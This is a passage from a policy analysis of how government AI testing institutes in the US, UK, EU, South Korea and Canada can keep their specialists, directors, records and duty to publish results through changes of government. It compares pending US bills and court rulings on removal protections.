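The European Union's AI Office is less vulnerable to elections. It is a directorate of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and it enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New commissioners could change its priorities but could not repeal the act without the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Its staffing problems come mostly from short contracts and slow growth.

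In May 2024 the European Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to Gazette.ie's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in 2026 that the office had about that many, but only 40 worked on AI safety. The rest included lawyers, policy staff and administrators. The question of staffing arose because Anthropic's Mythos model had raised doubts about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its own rules.

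The office had also planned to hire 53 more people, partly to centralise enforcement of the act, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. The office does not seem to publish a vacancy total. If the 53 posts are in addition to the 140 and were all still empty, the office would be about 27 per cent below its planned size. There is also no reliable public list of senior departures in 2026, so there could have been turnover among senior staff even though the headcount held steady.

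In a July recruitment notice, the European Commission (2026) offered some specialists little job security. The office sought contract staff, mainly for its units on AI safety and on regulation and compliance. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended to at most six years in total. If all 40 safety staff were on these terms and each stayed the full six years, the office would have to replace six or seven of them every year. Some probably have permanent posts, but others will leave early because the EU pays contract staff on fixed scales and cannot match a frontier developer's offer.

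As in Gailmard and Patty's model, the six-year limit gives specialists less reason to master the job, even if every politician in Brussels supports the office. It would also force people out when they are most useful. Someone hired in late 2026 would have to leave by late 2032, with six years' experience of how developers respond to the law.

The office has a legal power that the British and South Korean institutes lack. Since August 2026 it can require developers to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models. This power does not depend on good relations with developers, as a voluntary testing agreement does. But the office needs staff who know what to ask for and how to test what they receive, and developers will find it easier to satisfy inspectors who are new to the job.

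### Research organisation or ministry

South Korea's experience gives some support for putting a testing institute inside a research organisation. ETRI hires the institute's staff through its own system, and ETRI's president, who serves a fixed term, stayed in the job when Lee took office. A ministry, by contrast, gets a new minister after most elections and can disappear, as Britain's science department did in July 2026.

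In the United States, however, housing the institute in a scientific agency did not stop the Commerce Department's political leaders from choosing its directors and rewriting its mission. The British institute grew rapidly inside a ministry. The type of host probably matters less than who appoints the director, who controls the budget and whether either can change suddenly.

Being in a ministry also helps an institute do its work. According to J-AISI's report, Britain placed its institute in a ministry to unify decisions on policy and technology. A British tester can therefore get a finding to a minister quickly. South Korea's institute is further from power and has had trouble getting enough staff and access, although this may be due more to its small budget and to the leading developers being American.

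Canada's mixed arrangement protects research better than testing. University scientists can continue their projects under almost any government while their grants last, but they cannot replace a permanent team that can examine an unreleased model at short notice.

There are too few institutes to separate the effect of the host organisation from other causes. Only three have been through a change of governing party: the American and South Korean institutes, which are inside research organisations, and the British one, which is inside a ministry. Only the American institute was badly disrupted. If research organisations protect institutes better than ministries do, the British one should have been disrupted instead, but even that result would occur by chance one time in three. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take at least six institutes, three of each kind, with all those in ministries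 failing and all the others surviving. The study of Brazilian schools, by comparison, could draw on thousands of towns.

Lee, Carney and Takaichi all had reasons to support AI testing, and concern about AI was growing throughout the period, so their institutes would probably have survived inside almost any host. Studying more institutes would not be enough to show whether the host matters if their governments all wanted to keep them. That would require a case in which a new government wants the work to stop. The nearest case so far is the United States after January 2025, though the Trump administration chose to redirect the institute rather than close it.

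## Proposals to protect technical capacity

Congress has never passed a law establishing the US institute, so a commerce secretary could close it as easily as Howard Lutnick renamed it. Several bills would establish it in law, but they would do less to protect its staff and almost nothing to make it publish its findings. The Supreme Court has also weakened restrictions on dismissing agency leaders, which are the usual way to protect an agency from a president.

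### A legal basis and a budget

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by California Republican Jay Obernolte, has made the most progress. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but it had apparently not reached the House floor by early December.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish the institute inside NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The director would evaluate American and foreign models, make voluntary testing agreements and support NIST's work on standards. The director would also take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council. That role in White House policy would have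 been useful in June 2026, when Trump's order on frontier models gave the institute at best an indirect say.

A legal basis would make the institute harder to abolish but would not protect its staff. Congress created the National Science Foundation by law in 1950, and the foundation still lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice what the institute received for fiscal 2026, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, $20 million would pay for 80 people and $100 million for 400, with nothing left for computing.

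Support for more funding is broad. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told lawmakers that the institute would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. ABC News reported that OpenAI also appealed for more money and support for the institute. OpenAI gains credibility when a well-equipped government team tests its models.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious draft on 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The two texts differ most on money and outside audits:

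| | H.R. 9363, committee text | Great American AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Director | The commerce secretary's choice; no fixed term | Same |
| Experts on higher pay | Up to 15 | No limit |
| Publication | Evaluations at the director's discretion | Periodic summaries of outside audits |
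| Expiry | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |

Under the draft, the institute could charge fees to large developers and to the outside auditors it licenses. The money would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend from it without waiting for Congress. This would protect the institute from budget cuts, much as the Federal Reserve is protected by having its own income. But the draft gives the director 27 duties, including listing the occupations that need AI training, so the extra money would have to pay for much more work.

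The draft's chances, unlike those of H.R. 9363, also depend on a dispute over state AI laws that has little to do with the institute. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override several state laws on frontier developers.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell reintroduced a narrower Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in February 2026. It would authorise the institute and create testbeds (shared testing facilities) with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026). MeriTalk reported that a Senate committee approved a version by voice vote in 2024. The House draft includes some of the bill's text.

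### Protecting the director

Neither House text would have prevented the vacancy that began in July 2026. Both give the commerce secretary three months to appoint the first director but set no deadline for replacing one who leaves. The secretary could also dismiss a director at any time.

The traditional remedy is a fixed term with removal only "for cause", meaning neglect, misconduct or incompetence, not a disagreement over policy. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) this protection in 1914, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities.

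On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for President Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that similar protections against removal at dozens of agencies now appear precarious.

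The Federal Reserve narrowly kept its protection. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, stay in office while her lawsuit continued. Trump had tried to remove her over alleged false statements in mortgage agreements. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the majority relied on the Fed's resemblance to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated independently of the president. An AI testing institute founded in 2023 has no such history to support the same protection.

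The National Transportation Safety Board is a closer precedent, because it investigates accidents and recommends improvements but does not regulate. Its members have five-year terms and the same protection on paper as the FTC's. Trump fired its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, according to Democracy Forward, which supports his lawsuit. The Senate confirmed a successor 50 to 45 in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026) reported.

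In March 2026 the White House fired a second NTSB member, Todd Inman, over alleged alcohol-related misconduct. Funk (2026) reported in *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* that this left the board short-staffed, with more than 1,000 investigations open. If the allegation is true, the dismissal may have been lawful even under the old rules.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing. Brown's term ends on 31 December 2026, so even if he won now, he would have almost no time left to serve. A testing institute could not wait that long for a court to reinstate its director, because many of its tests would be out of date by then.

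A protected director of the US institute would still have a better case than Slaughter did. The commerce secretary would appoint her, which would probably make her an "inferior officer", and the Court did not decide how far Congress can protect such officials. The Court also did not define the limits of executive power. It said that an agency exercises this power when it carries out a law against private parties, for instance by making rules for them or suing them, but it left open whether some offices have none. H.R. 9363 gives the director no regulatory or enforcement authority, so she could argue that her office has no executive power. Under the Great American AI Act, she would license auditors and refer violations to the attorney general, so the president would have a stronger claim to control her. Congress may therefore have to choose between giving the institute power over developers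 and giving its director secure tenure.

Other measures would reduce vacancies with less legal risk. Congress could set a deadline for each new appointment and require a career deputy to fill the post until then. A fixed term without protection from removal would be a weaker safeguard. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey less than four years into his. Senate confirmation would give senators some influence over the choice but could make vacancies longer.

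### Keeping the specialists

Under H.R. 9363, the secretary could pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president earns, well above the top of the main federal pay scale. NIST already has similar authority for 15 people, and the Great American AI Act would remove that limit. Obernolte proposed removing the limit from H.R. 9363 as well but withdrew the amendment. If the bill's $20 million paid for 80 people, fewer than one in five could receive the higher pay.

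Even a modest raise could persuade some officials to learn the parts of the job that no company would pay for. In the numerical example based on Gailmard and Patty's model, an official with a 50 per cent chance of keeping her job gained 11 from learning it, just short of the 12 she needed to break even. If higher pay meant that she gave up 4 by staying instead of 6, she would gain 4 + 0.5 × (20 − 4) = 12. Better pay can therefore make up for some job insecurity, even if it does not match a developer's offer.

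Renewable terms would help most if they ended at different times. If an agency hires a whole team at once for four years, a new administration can let every contract expire in the same year. If a quarter of the contracts end each year, the administration can remove only a quarter of the team this way in its first year. Neither House text provides for such terms.

Congress could also limit Schedule Policy/Career by stating in law that the exclusion from job protection covers only political appointees. The Biden administration did this by regulation, but its successor replaced the rule. A law would last longer but would mainly help policy advisers. To prevent a repeat of the early 2025 dismissals, it would also have to restrict mass dismissals of employees on probation, for instance by requiring evidence about each person's work. Such a law might face a constitutional challenge, because the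 Court did not address civil service protections in *Slaughter* and their status remains uncertain.

Specialists could instead work outside the civil service. Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, so most of the scientists there are not federal employees. Non-profits and universities run federally funded research centres for government sponsors, and most staff there are not federal employees either. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that these centres assess AI models. The 2025 cuts relied mostly on federal employment rules and would not have applied directly to staff at the laboratories or centres. Both can also offer higher pay than the civil service, and several laboratories have secure facilities for classified work.

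The laboratories' staff still depend on a contract that the sponsoring department can reduce or end. Using contractors does not guarantee that knowledge survives, either. The nuclear weapons agency relied on them and still lost the ability to make a warhead material. The Senate bill's testbeds would be a cautious way to start, because the laboratories would gain experience of AI testing while the institute kept its own team.

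A non-profit NIST foundation could raise private money for the agency's work, including fellowships and equipment. H.R. 9363 does not create one. Such a foundation would be most useful if it refused money from frontier developers, since the institute would otherwise rely on donations from companies it tests.

### Keeping the knowledge

Neither House text would require the institute to save its test settings or record who can run each test. The draft would, however, require a developer that redacts part of a required safety report to keep the redacted information for at least five years. Congress could impose a similar duty on the institute at little cost.

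A good handover rule would also require staff to check that the records work. Someone who did not build a test could try to run it from the written instructions, and the team could correct any mistakes. This would take time from new evaluations, but it would reveal gaps in the instructions while the person who built the test was still there to fill them.

H.R. 9363 would require an annual report to Congress on the institute's budget and on any staff shortages that affect its work. The bill would also allow the director to exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, such as the British one.

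A reserve of former staff would be most valuable after a mass dismissal, when nobody remains to teach newcomers. Neither text creates such a reserve, but agencies can already appoint "special government employees" for up to 130 days a year. Reservists who had joined AI developers would have to stay out of evaluations, as Paul Christiano does, so most of the reserve would have to come from universities and non-profits. Reservists would also need current clearances for classified tests.

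### Making results public

H.R. 9363 would not have prevented the pause in the institute's public reports in June 2026, because it lets the director publish evaluations but does not require her to. An earlier text, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), included a duty to publish standards and best practices. The committee's version, dated six days later, left that duty out.

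Both versions also bar the institute from publishing information a developer has supplied unless the developer consents. This is reasonable for trade secrets. But if a court read "information" to include the results of tests on a supplied model, a company could block an unfavourable report about its product.

The Great American AI Act would require public summaries of outside auditors' findings, with redactions for trade secrets, national security and public safety. Because the summaries would combine many audits, they might not reveal which model had failed. In a letter his office published as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked for more disclosure about individual models than the bill would require, but his request was not binding.

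Congress could instead require the institute to publish a short result for each model within a fixed time, or to announce that it had withheld the result and name who made that decision. Officials could keep dangerous details secret, but the public would know the model had been tested. This requirement would also be legally safer than protecting the director because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies do their work.

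### Testing outside government

Others want bodies outside government to test models. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal regulator. The industry would pay for the AI body, technical experts would staff it, and the government would oversee it (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026).

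The Trump administration is considering something similar. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, may allow developers to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. A later administration could withdraw its support for the organisation unless Congress gave it a legal basis.

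A private body could pay well and would keep its staff when a president left office. But if developers controlled its budget or board, they might press it for favorable results, just as politicians can press a government institute. Hassabis's plan for government oversight would reduce this risk if the government kept enough experts to judge the body's work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse and could not choose a lenient auditor, as they apparently can under the September accord. The federation cites *Slaughter*, which left independent agencies less independent, as a reason to rely on outside auditors. But a president could also pressure the clearinghouse over which auditors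 it accredits and assigns. Companies that expected bad results might not opt in.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July, would require independent audits of large developers. It would also set a single national standard and require companies to report incidents (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

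If the government lost its testers, outside audits would continue but would not replace the government's own judgement. During the dispute over Fable 5, officials needed people they trusted to tell them within days how serious a jailbreak was.

### How the proposals compare

The scores below are judgements based on what has happened to federal agencies since 2025. A measure scores 2 if it would probably prevent most of the damage from a threat, 1 if it would help somewhat and 0 if it would do little.

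| Proposal | Mass dismissal | Voluntary exit | Vacant leadership | Change of mission | Suppression of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and duties, as in H.R. 9363 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Larger budget and fee income | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-term director, removable only for cause | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Appointment deadline and career deputy | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Limits on Schedule Policy/Career | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
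| Higher pay and renewable terms | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| National laboratory or research centre | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NIST foundation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Required records and handover | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reserve of former staff | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Duty to publish | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Outside auditors or an industry body | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The protected director scores at most 1 because a court might strike the protection down or take too long to enforce it. She could also resign, as Chris Fall did. A duty to publish gets some credit for retention because testers have more reason to stay if people outside the agency will read their work. Laboratories score 0 on suppression because the department that pays for a test usually controls the report.

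### Democratic control and outdated missions

Roberts objected to insulating agencies from the president. He argued that doing so often just makes officials more dependent on Congress and does not produce neutral government by experts. He wrote that nobody may "saddle" a president "with those with whom he cannot work".

This argument is strongest for officials who regulate companies, but testers only report what a model can do. A president who learns that a model can break into power stations can still allow its release. If the result is public, voters can judge that choice, so a duty to publish results increases democratic control. A director whom nobody could remove is harder to defend, because she would decide which dangers to test for, which is partly a political decision.

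A law could also tie the institute to an outdated idea of the risks. The June draft of the Great American AI Act defined frontier models by training compute, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Seven weeks later, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act described that bill's coverage in terms of spending on AI research and development. If Congress had passed the June draft immediately, it might already have been reconsidering the definition.

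H.R. 9363 handles this better by letting the institute define the systems it covers and update the definition. The bill names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so it would put much of the mission Trump set for the institute in 2025 into law. But the director could evaluate any other system he or she considered relevant. That would keep the mission from becoming outdated, though it would also let a new director neglect work that the previous one thought essential.

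The expiry dates are another safeguard against outdated rules. If Congress passed either text in 2027, it would still be in force when the next president takes office in January 2029 but would expire before the following inauguration in 2033. Congress would have to renew the institute's legal basis to protect it through a second transition.

### What the next Congress could do

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it has not passed will lapse. Democrats, who won both houses in November, could reintroduce them, but each would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities in both houses to override his veto.

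Proposals to give the institute a legal basis and more money have the best prospects. Republicans on the House Science Committee voted for H.R. 9363, and their chairman, Brian Babin, supported raising the institute's budget. A House supporter of the Great American AI Act had already begun seeking more money for it in the fiscal 2027 spending bills, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Spending bills also need Trump's signature, but he needs them to keep the government open. Congress could use a spending bill to set a minimum budget for the institute or require it to publish results.

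Trump would almost certainly veto a bill that limited Schedule Policy/Career or provided for a director he could not remove. The prospects for outside audits are harder to predict, because the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties but the administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

Congress can do some things on its own. Committees can hold hearings and use subpoenas to demand the answers that Representative Ro Khanna requested by letter in August, though the administration could resist and a court fight might last months. The Senate can refuse to confirm a future NIST director who will not commit to publishing test results, at the risk of leaving another post vacant.

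Congress could also ask the Government Accountability Office, its own auditor, to examine the institute. Auditors could count the testers who have left since January 2025 and find out how many tests only one remaining employee knows how to run.
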